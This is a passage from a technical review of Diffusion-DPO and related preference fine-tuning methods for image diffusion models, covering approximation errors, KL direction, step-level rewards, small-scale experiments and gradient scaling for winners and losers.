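The two probabilities in each image's column multiply to 2/27, so all three ELBOs are equal and every surrogate margin is zero, as it should be when the rewards are equal. Yet the model generates A too often. The Jensen step would exclude this model, because the final loss penalizes margins that vary with the noise, and this model's margin between A and B is $\log 4$ for one noise and $-\log 4$ for the other. But the final loss also penalizes the ideal model, whose log-ratio is constant only when summed over all timesteps.

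### A starting noise that the model cannot change

Whether a real model can reach $p^*$ is another matter. Some starting noises may lead to better images than others, and $p^*$ starts from those more often. A diffusion model always starts from the same standard Gaussian. With the start held fixed, the best trajectories are

$$p^*_{\mathrm{fixed}}(x_{0:T}) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})\,\frac{\exp(r(x_0)/\beta)}{Z(x_T)}, \qquad Z(x_T) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x_0)}{\beta}\right)\Big|\,x_T\right]$$

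The normalizer now depends on the starting noise, so summing over trajectories no longer gives the target. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the initial value function bias.

Suppose there are two starting noises and two images, the reference model produces each image half the time, and the reward triples the weight of the better one. The target distribution then gives the better image 75% of the time. If one noise leads to the better image 90% of the time and the other leads to the worse image 90% of the time, the best model with a fixed distribution of starting noise produces the better image only 61% of the time. If the noise determines the image completely, that falls to 50%, the same as the reference. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describe this last case when they say that naive fine-tuning of a noiseless sampler has no effect.

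Their remedy is a "memoryless" noise schedule, under which the sampler adds so much fresh noise that the final image is independent of the starting point. $Z(x_T)$ is then constant and the bias disappears. In the limit of small steps, the sampler of Ho and colleagues follows this schedule, so the bias is a minor concern for the kind of model that Diffusion-DPO's derivation assumes. It isn't quite zero in practice, because Stable Diffusion 1.5's schedule leaves a coefficient of about 0.07 on the image at the last timestep.

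*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) notes that the bias is largest for flow matching models, because their usual sampler makes the image a deterministic function of the starting noise. It adds that a model fine-tuned with any schedule other than the memoryless one is tied to the schedule it was trained with at generation time. The smallest flow matching weight in *Linear-DPO*, $(1-t)/t$, corresponds to the memoryless schedule. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) reports that running a memoryless sampler requires clipping near the initial noise and taking smaller steps. DPO training on finished images needs neither, because it never runs the sampler.

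Each denoising step must also be able to take its ideal form, which is the reference step multiplied by $\exp\big((V_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) - V_t(x_t))/\beta\big)$, as with a penalty that varies by timestep. Here $V_t(x_t)$ is the value of a noisy image, which with a single beta is $V_t(x_t) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\exp(r(x_0)/\beta)\mid x_t]$.

If $V_{t-1}$ is close to a straight line over the width of one step, the result is again a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_t^2$, and its mean shifts by $\sigma_t^2\,\nabla V_{t-1}/\beta$. If $V_{t-1}$ bends sharply within a step, a Gaussian no longer fits the result. With a thousand small steps, the Gaussian approximation should be close, but a very small $\beta$ makes the exponent steeper and the approximation worse.

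### Forward and reverse KL

In the DMPO paper, Li and colleagues object to how Diffusion-DPO treats models that fall short of the optimum. They argue that it minimizes a forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_\theta)$, which is large when the model puts little probability where the target has more. A model too simple to match the target then spreads out to cover all of it. DMPO instead minimizes the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|p^*)$, which penalizes probability placed where the target has little, so a simple model concentrates on the target's main peak.

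Under their theorem, the trajectory loss has the same gradient as a forward KL divergence from $p^*$ to a distribution proportional to $p_\theta^{\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\beta}$. The proof replaces each pair with $K$ complete trajectories, all sampled from the reference model, and lets $K$ go to infinity. It weights each trajectory by its exponentiated reward, which is reasonable because a Bradley–Terry chooser would pick each one with probability proportional to that weight. The other assumptions don't hold for Diffusion-DPO, which uses pairs of finished images. In Pick-a-Pic, those images come largely from models other than the reference model. The theorem also applies to the loss before the posterior substitution and the Jensen step.

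If a fraction $\pi$ of people prefer the first image in a pair and the model's scaled margin is $u$, the expected DPO loss is a constant plus the forward KL divergence, from $(\pi, 1-\pi)$ to $(\sigma(u), 1-\sigma(u))$. A sufficiently flexible model can reduce this divergence to zero, and the reverse KL is zero at the same point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two objectives share an optimum and base their argument on networks with limited flexibility.

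The loss they actually train with does not keep that optimum when people disagree. It treats every recorded winner as having had a fixed probability $1-\alpha$ of winning, with $\alpha = 0.01$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL:

$$f(u) = \mathrm{KL}\big((\sigma(u),\,1-\sigma(u))\,\big\|\,(1-\alpha,\,\alpha)\big)$$

For this $\alpha$, the derivative of the DMPO loss is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,(u - 4.6)$. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss is smallest at a margin of $4.6\,(2\pi - 1)$. For a pair on which 75% of people agree, this margin is 2.3, while the Bradley–Terry value is 1.1. DMPO therefore exaggerates moderate preferences, which could improve scores for reasons unrelated to the direction of the KL.

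DMPO's Jensen step is also less secure than Diffusion-DPO's. Diffusion-DPO applies Jensen's inequality to $-\log\sigma$, which is convex everywhere. For DMPO, Li and colleagues show that $f$ is convex on an interval around zero and assume that the interval is wide enough. For $\alpha = 0.01$, the interval runs from about −0.4 to 5.6. They argue that the margin stays inside it during training, but Jensen's inequality is applied to the margins of individual draws, which can easily fall below −0.4. With two equally likely draws of 0 and −6, the average of $f$ is 3.1, while $f$ at the average margin is 4.2, so the claimed upper bound is lower than the quantity it should bound. A second theorem, which matches DMPO's gradient to that of reinforcement learning, holds only for $\beta = 1$.

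In a small experiment, they trained a two-dimensional diffusion model on points around (3, 3). The preferred points came from two clusters in a 6:4 ratio, around (4.3, 4.3) and (1.8, 1.8), and the rejected points came from one cluster around (4.5, 0.8). Diffusion-DPO moved its samples away from the rejected cluster but spread them fairly evenly, while DMPO concentrated them on the larger preferred cluster.

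If winners and losers are drawn independently, the reward that explains the choices is the log of the ratio of the winners' density to the losers'. The optimum is the reference distribution multiplied by that ratio to the power $1/\beta$, which is not the distribution of preferred points. At $\beta = 1$, it would put about 98% of its mass around (2.6, 10), far from both preferred clusters. Samples gathering on one cluster are therefore weak evidence that a model solved the original problem better.

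The image results don't clearly support the forward-KL explanation either. Fine-tuning on the winners alone is the simplest way to minimize forward KL. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, it scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on all five automatic scorers with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but lower on all five with SDXL. This difference seems more likely to come from the quality of the training images relative to the model's own, since imitating them helps a weaker model more. In direct comparisons on the same prompts, the scorer PickScore rated DMPO's images higher than Diffusion-DPO's 73.4% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only 51.5% with SDXL.

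Han and colleagues put the flow matching version of Diffusion-DPO in the opposite category, "implicit reverse KL", and call their link to it heuristic. Both labels have some basis. The derivation of DPO shows that the regularized reward problem is a reverse KL minimization, but DPO solves it by maximum likelihood on people's choices, which is a forward KL minimization.

### Rewards for individual denoising steps

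D3PO (Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the hidden trajectories by generating its own. The model produces two images for a prompt and keeps every intermediate version. A reward model or a person ranks the final images, and D3PO applies this ranking to every timestep:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}\right)$$

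D3PO needs no posterior substitution because the model sampled each step from a known Gaussian. But it cannot use an existing collection of finished images, because their trajectories are unknown.

If denoising is treated as a sequence of decisions, we have to decide how much credit each step deserves. Later methods predict the clean image from each intermediate version and use the reward of that prediction. *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (Wu, Huang and colleagues) objects that this reward is a Q-value, the expected final reward given the steps so far, and that one step's contribution should be the difference between successive Q-values.

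The ideal step above supports the general point, since its log-ratio is a difference of values, $V_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) - V_t(x_t)$, divided by beta. (Under the KL penalty, $V$ is the log of an average exponential, whereas Wu and colleagues use a plain expected reward.) However, the correction often makes no difference. In RDPO, the method Wu and colleagues propose, both candidates for $x_{t-1}$ come from the same $x_t$, so subtracting the value of $x_t$ cannot change which candidate ranks higher.

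They report that their step reward raised an aesthetic score from 6.96 to 7.28 on prompts about animals, so the gain probably has another source. Their printed formula may be relevant, because it subtracts the value of the less noisy image from that of the noisier one, which makes an improvement negative.

The objection is stronger against D3PO, although Wu and colleagues direct it at the methods that use predicted images. D3PO compares steps from two unrelated trajectories. If one started from noise that happened to favor a better image, all its later steps may be labeled as preferred because of that noise, but a single step's log-ratio can represent only what that step changed. Diffusion-DPO has the same mismatch after it applies Jensen's inequality, because each timestep's log-ratio then has its own sigmoid but still uses the label of the whole image.

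In *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) define the advantage $A_t$ of a step as the change it makes in the expected final reward, assuming the reference model takes the remaining steps. The reward of an image is then the value of the starting noise plus the sum of the advantages. This identity holds on every trajectory ending at the image, so they can average over the forward process without approximation. They treat the value of the starting noise as a constant and drop it, which is justified only if the sampler is nearly memoryless.

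After a Jensen step, their loss resembles Diffusion-DPO's with an additional term. For one image, let $d = \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the change that training has made to the noise prediction. Diffusion-DPO uses the change in denoising error, and Zhang and colleagues subtract $\|d\|^2$ from it:

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2 - \|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2 - \|d\|^2 = -2\,\langle \epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}},\ d\rangle$$

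Zhang and colleagues interpret the extra term as keeping the model closer to the reference on losers than on winners. As a side effect, because the right-hand side is linear in $d$, the winner's contribution to the margin keeps growing even after the prediction has passed the true noise and the denoising error has begun to rise. In Diffusion-DPO, the winner's contribution is greatest when the prediction equals the true noise. Near the reference, the two losses have the same gradient. The paper's experiments don't test the new loss, because they use DPOK, a reinforcement learning method, to fine-tune the models.

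Their claim to introduce no approximation error holds for their own step-level problem, but the solution to that problem is a different image distribution from DPO's. They reweight each step by the exponential of the expected reward, whereas the DPO optimum uses the expected exponential of the reward. Suppose beta is 1 and the reference model's first step is equally likely to take either of two routes, one leading to an image with reward 1 and the other to an even chance of rewards 0 and 2. The expected rewards are equal, so the step-level solution also takes both routes equally often, and it produces the reward-2 image 44% of the time, compared with 53% for the DPO optimum.

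### A score conditioned on preference

Zhu, Xiao and Honavar, in *DSPO*, start from score matching, the view of diffusion training in which the network learns the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. They fault Diffusion-DPO for carrying a loss over from language models and say that its upper-bounded form may limit performance. Their alternative treats "people prefer this image" as a condition on generation, much like a prompt. By Bayes' rule, the score to learn is

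$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid c, \text{preferred}) = \nabla\log p(x_t\mid c) + \nabla\log P(\text{preferred}\mid x_t, c)$$

The last term pushes each noisy image towards versions that people are more likely to prefer. The conditioned score is a coherent target and stays close to what the network learned in pretraining. But taken literally, it is a much weaker target than DPO's. If both images in a comparison come from the reference model, half of all images win, so conditioning on a win can at most double the density of any image. DPO's factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ has no such limit. The conditioned distribution is the distribution of winners, so a perfect model could learn it by ordinary training on the winners alone. To favour preferred images more strongly, the method has to give the preference term extra weight, and the result is no longer the distribution given by Bayes' rule.

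Comparisons of DSPO with Diffusion-DPO don't settle which target is better. Zhu, Xiao and Honavar report that DSPO had the best win rates on three datasets, as judged by reward models. Kang and colleagues report that, on SDXL with Pick-a-Pic prompts, DSPO's images got a higher PickScore than the base model's 70.0% of the time. Li and colleagues trained DSPO with its released code and obtained 56.3% on that dataset, against 74.5% for the public Diffusion-DPO checkpoint.

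### An image's label at every noise level

Diffusion-DPO uses the label of the finished pair at every timestep, which Liu and colleagues call an assumption of static preferences. Near the end of the noising process, nobody could tell from the two noisy images which one came from the winner. A classifier that sees only those images should therefore predict 50% for each, which corresponds to a margin of zero.

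But the denoising errors also depend on the clean images, through the noise that the network should have predicted. Let $\hat x_0$ be the reference model's guess at the clean image and $\delta$ the shift that training has made in that guess. For either image,

$$e_{\mathrm{ref}} - e_\theta = \mathrm{SNR}(t)\,\big(2\,\langle x_0 - \hat x_0,\ \delta\rangle - \|\delta\|^2\big)$$

With shared noise, the two noisy images are almost identical at the noisiest timesteps, so $\hat x_0$ and $\delta$ are almost the same for both. Nearly everything cancels, and for a scale $s_t$ the margin becomes

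$$2\,s_t\,\mathrm{SNR}(t)\,\langle x^w_0 - x^l_0,\ \delta\rangle$$

The loss is then a logistic regression that predicts the label from the difference between the clean images, with $2 s_t\,\mathrm{SNR}(t)\,\delta$ as its coefficients. The label still indicates which direction the model should move its average guess, but the size of the move is a problem. The best coefficients depend on people's preferences and not on the noise level, so $\delta$ must grow as the SNR falls, about sevenfold between steps 900 and 1000 with a constant scale on the linear schedule. In the ideal model, $\delta$ instead levels off at the difference between the average images of the target and reference distributions.

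An example in which each image is replaced by a single number shows the size of the mismatch. The reference distribution is a standard Gaussian, the reward is linear, and the loss uses the derived timestep weights. The table gives the ideal model's average margin at individual timesteps, as a multiple of the pair's full margin. These multiples average about 1 over all timesteps.

| Timestep | Ideal model's margin |
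|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1.9 |
| 350 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 0.8 |
| 900 | 0.005 |
| 1000 | 0.0008 |

A single sigmoid around the sum would preserve these differences. With a separate sigmoid for each timestep, the loss at step 900 is lowest when that step's margin equals the full margin, which requires a shift about 200 times the ideal one. In real images, broad features such as overall brightness survive more noise than a single standard Gaussian number does. The mismatch would therefore begin at noisier steps, but it would be in the same direction.

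The Jensen step therefore moves the optimum as well as raising the loss. A perfectly trained model would overcorrect at the noisiest timesteps, where it determines the broad layout of an image. Real training stops well short of this, partly because the gradients at those timesteps are small. Still, Kang and colleagues measured a divergence when they sampled noisy timesteps more often, which fits this prediction.

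One fix is to replace the label with a target suited to each noise level. Kim and colleagues train one model on winners and another on losers, then use the two models' noise predictions as contrasting targets at every timestep. Where the noise has erased the differences between winners and losers, the two predictions should be nearly the same, so a model trained on these targets has little to learn there.

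## Small experiments in which the true DPO loss can be estimated

The arguments so far show how Diffusion-DPO could go wrong, but not how far wrong it goes in an actual training run. With a small enough model, one can estimate the true DPO loss during Diffusion-DPO training and compare it with the Diffusion-DPO loss. Kawata and colleagues did this using points in a plane instead of images.

### Diffusion-DPO on two clusters of points

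The reference model was a four-layer network trained as a diffusion model of an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centred at (−2.5, 0) and (2.5, 0), each with variance 1 horizontally and 5 vertically. Both points in every preference pair were samples from this model, and the point nearer to (2.5, 0) was always the preferred one. Fine-tuning started from the reference model and used Diffusion-DPO with a beta of 0.1 and a constant timestep weight of 0.5.

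The true loss depends on the ratio of the trained model's density to the reference model's at each point in a pair. Kawata and colleagues estimated this ratio by running each model's sampler 100 times for every point. They trained once with the Diffusion-DPO loss alone and once with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model. The second run used four times as many iterations and five times the learning rate. The last column below shows results for their own method, dual averaging.

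| | Reference | Diffusion-DPO, no penalty, 50 iterations | Diffusion-DPO, penalty, 200 iterations | Dual averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True DPO loss | 0.346 | 0.340 | 0.343 | 0.328 |
| Supposed upper bound | – | 0.311 | 0.337 | – |
| Average distance from (2.5, 0) | 3.256 | 3.011 | 3.303 | 2.022 |

(The reference model's loss is half of $\log 2$ because the formula averages over all ordered pairs and counts only those in which the first point wins.)

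In the run without a penalty, the surrogate loss fell by 0.035 and the true loss by only 0.006. The surrogate is supposed to be an upper bound on the true loss, but it ended up below the true loss in both this run and the run with a penalty. Kawata and colleagues attribute this to the posterior substitution and conclude that the bound may be too loose to serve as a surrogate. "Loose" understates the problem, since a loose upper bound would be too far above the true loss.

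Diffusion-DPO looks worse in the plotted curves than in the table. Without the penalty, the true loss diverged upward during training. At 50 iterations it was below its starting value, so either it rose later or it had already risen from an even lower value. Kawata and colleagues think the likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning destroys what the model had learned, because no extra penalty kept the model close to the reference.

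The penalty prevented this, but the model then barely improved. Its average distance from the preferred point was slightly greater than the reference model's, but the difference is within the sampling error of about 0.07 for each average of 1,000 points.

### Other possible causes of the reversal

If the surrogate falls below the true loss, the posterior substitution or the constant weight could be the cause, but the Jensen step could not. While margins are small, doubling the weight roughly doubles how far the surrogate loss falls for the same model, without changing the true loss. Whether the surrogate ends up above or below the true loss therefore depends partly on the chosen weight.

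If the training loss used the same 100 noise levels as the sampler, the derived weight is about 0.1 at nine levels in ten and exceeds 0.5 only at the one or two least noisy. The constant weight of 0.5 would then inflate most terms in the margin four- or fivefold. The surrogate fell five or six times as far as the true loss in one run and about three times as far in the other, so the weight alone might explain much of the reversal. Kawata and colleagues left other weightings to future work.

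Noise in the density ratios is a weaker explanation. With a beta of 0.1, random errors of a factor of 2.7 in every density ratio would raise the reported loss by only about 0.001. To produce the whole difference of 0.029, the estimates would need a large systematic error, about a factor of three in the winner's density ratio relative to the loser's, which is possible where samples are sparse. The noise matters more for small changes. The fall from 0.346 to 0.343 corresponds to an average difference in log-ratios of about 0.1, which might be noise.

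The rise in the true loss is better evidence against the surrogate than the reversal is, because a constant that only rescales the margin would not make the two losses move in opposite directions. The labels can't explain the rise either. The nearer point always wins, so the DPO loss has no finite optimum, and successful descent would have kept lowering it by concentrating the model ever more tightly around (2.5, 0). We can't tell from the rise alone which approximation caused it, since uneven weighting across noise levels could also make training increase the true loss.

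Another reason for caution is that the reference model seems to have been a rough copy of the mixture. Its samples were on average 3.26 from (2.5, 0), while the average for the mixture as specified should be about 3.8. A reference model with a substantial ELBO gap can misdirect Diffusion-DPO from the first step, so a better-trained one might have given a better result.

### Minimizing the DPO loss without a likelihood

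Kawata and colleagues write the trained distribution as the reference distribution times a correction, $q(x) \propto e^{-f(x)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, where the potential $f$ is a neural network. The reference density and the normalizer cancel in the margin, which is exactly $f(x^l) - f(x^w)$, so this alternative never computes the density of an image or a point.

They then minimize the DPO loss plus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$, with $\lambda = 0.04$, treating the whole distribution as the thing to adjust. This requires the loss's functional derivative, $D(x)$, which measures how the loss changes when a little probability moves to $x$. Write $m(x,x')$ for beta times the margin of $x$ over $x'$. For DPO,

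$$D(x) = -\beta\,\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\mathbf{1}_{x\succ x'}\,\sigma(-m(x,x')) - \mathbf{1}_{x'\succ x}\,\sigma(-m(x',x))\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the stated preference holds and 0 otherwise. Wins make $D(x)$ lower and losses make it higher, with the most weight on comparisons that the current potential gets wrong. Everything in the formula comes from $f$ and from samples of the reference model.

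Dual averaging is an optimization method that keeps a running average of all the derivatives so far and gives more weight to recent ones. In each round, Kawata and colleagues compute $D_k$ at 1,000 sampled points and train a new network to match

$$f_{k+1} \approx \frac{k}{k+2}\,f_k + \frac{2k}{\lambda\,(k+1)(k+2)}\,D_k$$

(The paper's simplified version of this formula, and its pseudocode, have $k$ in place of $k+1$. That doubles the new term in the opening round and matters little later.)

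The convergence guarantees hold if each network matches its target closely and the derivative is bounded and changes smoothly with the distribution. If the loss is also convex, its average over $K$ rounds approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/K$. Without convexity, the theorems show only that successive distributions stop changing much and, for a variant that the experiments didn't use, that the derivative flattens out.

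The DPO loss fits these assumptions poorly. If there are two outcomes, A always beats B, and beta is 0.1, then as the probability of A approaches 1, the loss behaves like the probability of B to the power 0.1, which is concave. The derivative is also unbounded, because of the factor $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)/q(x)$. So the theorem that assumes convexity doesn't apply, and the other theorem applies only if the density ratio is bounded away from zero. Kawata and colleagues clip the derivative in their image experiments.

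### Sampling with Doob's h-transform

The potential defines a distribution but provides no way to sample from it. For that, Kawata and colleagues use Doob's h-transform, a general rule for changing the drift of a random process so that its endpoints follow a reweighted distribution. They keep the reference model's denoising network and add a correction to its score at every step:

$$u(x_t, t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{-f(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

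The expectation is over all the ways the reference model might finish denoising $x_t$, so the correction steers towards noisy points that tend to lead to samples with low $f$. The correction is the gradient of the value $V_t$ from the previous section, divided by $\beta$, with $-f$ in place of $r/\beta$.

A separate theorem bounds the sampling error. It assumes smooth scores, an accurate reference network and a density ratio that stays between two positive constants. Unlike guarantees for many other samplers, the bound doesn't get worse when the distribution has well-separated clusters.

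The simplest version runs many copies of the reference model to the end at each denoising step, so the number of network evaluations grows with the square of the number of steps. With the paper's 50 steps and 30,000 copies, generating one point takes about 38 million network evaluations, compared with 50 for ordinary sampling. The paper's reported 1,320 seconds for dual averaging cover only the training of the potential. Diffusion-DPO's 2,280 seconds for the penalized run include the time spent estimating the true loss, which ordinary training wouldn't need.

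Dual averaging reached the lowest true loss in the table, and its samples were about as close to (2.5, 0) as samples from the right-hand Gaussian alone would be, so the DPO objective was achievable here. Dual averaging always includes the penalty, so the fair comparison is with the penalized Diffusion-DPO run. Even then, the two methods train different networks in different ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two losses. The figure of 0.328 also comes from the potential, so it describes an ideal distribution that the sampler only approximates, while the Diffusion-DPO losses describe what the model actually generates.

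Kawata and colleagues also aligned a generator of small butterfly pictures towards light colours and a generator of head scans towards upright scans. The DPO loss plus penalty fell in both cases, but the researchers did not run Diffusion-DPO on either generator.

### A crystal generator and a one-dimensional mixture

In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) use the same representation to fit preferences between crystal structures. They also reduce the computation needed for sampling. A second network estimates the expectation in Doob's correction, and the sampler picks one of 32 candidates at each step, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

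In one test they compared exact margins with Diffusion-DPO's surrogate margins. They took 2,714 comparisons whose correct labels they knew, reversed a known fraction at random, and estimated that fraction from each kind of margin:

| Labels reversed | Estimate from exact margins | Estimate from surrogate margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

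When no labels were reversed, 193 comparisons still appeared more than 95% likely to be reversed under the surrogate margins, while none appeared more than 50% likely under the exact margins. The surrogate evidently gave many comparisons a large margin with the wrong sign, which looks like a reversed label.

The likelihood approximation may not be the cause of this, however. The exact margins come from a network trained to score crystals, while the surrogate margins come from a network trained differently, which may have learned the preferences less well. Each surrogate margin also uses a single timestep, so sampling noise alone can give it the wrong sign. Averaging over many timesteps would remove that noise, but the paper doesn't report doing this. The result does show that a margin from a single draw is unreliable for an individual pair, which matters because Diffusion-DPO puts such a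 margin inside its sigmoid.

*FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) puts estimated densities into the DPO loss. The method is for generators that need only a few steps, so drawing many samples during training is practical. It estimates the density at a winner or loser by summing small Gaussian bumps, one centered on each sample. On a one-dimensional mixture with Bradley–Terry labels, four kinds of generator ended within a KL divergence of about 0.003 of the correct reweighted distribution.

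The DPO loss therefore leads to the right answer when the densities are good and the target is finite. Lee and colleagues did not train a diffusion model with the surrogate loss on the same mixture, the natural comparison. Their proof that the estimated loss converges to the DPO loss requires the number of samples to grow faster than $1/h^d$, where $h$ is the width of a bump and $d$ is the number of dimensions. At a width of 0.1, $1/h^d$ is 10 in one dimension and 10 billion in ten. For images, they measure distances between the outputs of a pretrained encoder, so their loss no longer uses the model's density over images.

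### A more decisive test

In two dimensions nobody has to estimate densities from samples. One can lay a grid over the plane, start with the Gaussian density of pure noise, and push it through the reverse process step by step, adding up at each grid point the contributions from all the others. A grid of 160 by 160 points and 100 steps is a light job for one GPU. The result is the model's density at every noise level, and from it the true margin, the posterior over trajectories and the ELBO gap for any point. (The likelihood formula based on a differential equation is less suitable. After fine-tuning, the equation and the step-by-step sampler may no longer generate the same distribution, and the derivation concerns the sampler.)

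The labels should come from a Bradley–Terry model with a known reward, so that the optimum is finite. A quadratic reward is convenient because reweighting a mixture of two Gaussians by it gives another mixture of two Gaussians, as *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) works out for a similar case. If $r/\beta$ is $-0.1$ times the squared distance from (2.5, 0), the right-hand cluster's share in Kawata and colleagues' mixture should rise from 50% to 89%, and a trained model's samples can be checked against that figure.

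At every checkpoint, one would then compute five losses on the same model and the same pairs: the true DPO loss, the trajectory loss, the loss with ELBOs, the final loss with derived weights, and the final loss with constant weights. The differences would show how much error each step of the derivation adds. Training a separate copy of the model on each loss, from the same start and with the same extra penalty for all copies or none, would show which of those errors change the trained model.

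The gradients should be checked separately from the loss. *Diffusion-DFL* (2025) uses a linear Gaussian model, where the true gradient of the log-likelihood has a closed form, and measures the angle between that gradient and the one estimated from an ELBO. Measuring this angle separately for winners and losers would test the prediction that the ELBO is a less reliable proxy for the log-likelihood when training lowers the ELBO than when training raises it.

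Even a clean result in two dimensions would need repeating in more, because the tiny errors per dimension that add up to a wrong margin for an image would be too small to detect in two. Diffusion-DPO could therefore pass the two-dimensional test and still fail on images. The grid becomes impractical after three or four dimensions, but the target distribution is still known, so one could measure how far each trained model ends up from it.

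## What happens to denoising errors when large image models are trained

Image generators are too large for that kind of test, but anyone training one can record its denoising errors. Diffusion-DPO is meant to lower the error on preferred images and raise it on rejected ones, but in practice both errors can rise.

### Errors rise on winners and losers alike

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 for 2,000 steps of 2,048 pairs each. They tracked the difference between the trained model's denoising error and the reference model's, separately for winners and losers. Both errors rose. The loser's rose faster, so the margin widened as intended, but sample images became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts. The winner's error also drifted upward under DMPO. With longer Diffusion-DPO training, the scores from two automatic scorers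 rose at first, then levelled off or declined.

A higher error on winners does not imply that the model's images are worse than before training. In the same paper, Diffusion-DPO's images beat those of the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 67% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scorers. (This figure probably comes from the public checkpoint and not from the run in the error curves.)

### Why the loss permits this

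As the worked example of one update showed, the loss depends only on a difference, so both errors can rise while it falls. Whether they do depends on the gradients. Let $G_w$ and $G_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's denoising errors with respect to the network's parameters. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta(G_w - \lambda G_l)$, where $\lambda = 1$ for Diffusion-DPO. (The sigmoid factor multiplies both gradients equally and can be absorbed into $\eta$.) To first order, the errors then change by

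$$\Delta e_w = -\eta\big(\|G_w\|^2 - \lambda\,G_w\cdot G_l\big), \qquad \Delta e_l = -\eta\big(G_w\cdot G_l - \lambda\,\|G_l\|^2\big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the winner's error rises if $G_w\cdot G_l$ is greater than $\|G_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the loser's to be longer.

The winner's and loser's gradients point in similar directions, which is unsurprising because the same network denoises both images for the same prompt. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) reports that the loser's gradient grows out of proportion to the winner's during training. The gradient of a squared error tends to grow with the error, so each update that raises the loser's error makes the next one stronger. The winner's gradient isn't amplified this way while its error is falling.

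A test in *DenseDPO* (2025) shows how this can damage features that the winner and loser share. The researchers blurred a central patch covering 6% of an encoded image and used the blurred version as the loser. The loser's denoising error was higher even outside the patch, where the two images were identical, and stronger blur increased the difference. The paper concludes that DPO training on such pairs raises the error in the unblurred regions.

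### Scaling down the loser's gradient

Fu and colleagues' remedy is to choose $\lambda$ so that the winner's error cannot rise to first order. If $G_w\cdot G_l$ is zero or negative, any $\lambda \geq 0$ will do. Otherwise the condition $\Delta e_w \leq 0$ gives

$$\lambda \leq \frac{\|G_w\|^2}{G_w\cdot G_l}$$

For example, let the winner's gradient have length 1 and the loser's length 1.5, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. Then $G_w\cdot G_l = 1.2$, and the changes for a step with $\eta = 1$ are:

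| $\lambda$ | Winner's error | Loser's error | Loser's change minus winner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Diffusion-DPO) | +0.20 | +1.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.83 (the limit) | 0 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.08 | 0.33 |

The margin widens in every row, but more slowly as $\lambda$ shrinks.

Computing this limit from the parameter gradients made each training step 72% slower. Fu and colleagues therefore use the gradients with respect to the network's outputs, which are just the residuals $g^w = \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w) - \epsilon$ and $g^l = \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l) - \epsilon$:

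$$\lambda_{\mathrm{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g^w\|^2}{g^w\cdot g^l}$$

They clip the result to between 0 and 1, and set it to 1 when $g^w\cdot g^l$ is not positive. The slack $\mu$, also between 0 and 1, compensates for ignoring how outputs depend on parameters. They scale only the loser's gradient, so the margin inside the sigmoid does not change.

The guarantee covers only a small step on a single pair with exact parameter gradients. A real step averages over 2,048 pairs, and the other pairs can raise this winner's error. Still, the method worked as designed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the winner's error dropped early and stayed low. The loser's error also fell, as in the last row of the example.

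Fu and colleagues also tested SDXL, Ovis-U1 (a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images) and FLUX.1-dev (a 12-billion-parameter flow matching model). In the table, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS V2 predict human preferences, while DPG-Bench and GenEval test how well images follow their prompts.

| Model and measure | Untuned | Diffusion-DPO | With scaled loser gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
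| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.2088 | 0.2131 | 0.2174 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ImageReward | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| SDXL, PickScore | 0.2290 | 0.2288 | 0.2308 |
| SDXL, ImageReward | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Ovis-U1, HPS V2 | 0.2986 | 0.2997 | 0.3082 |
| Ovis-U1, DPG-Bench | 83.7 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.71 |

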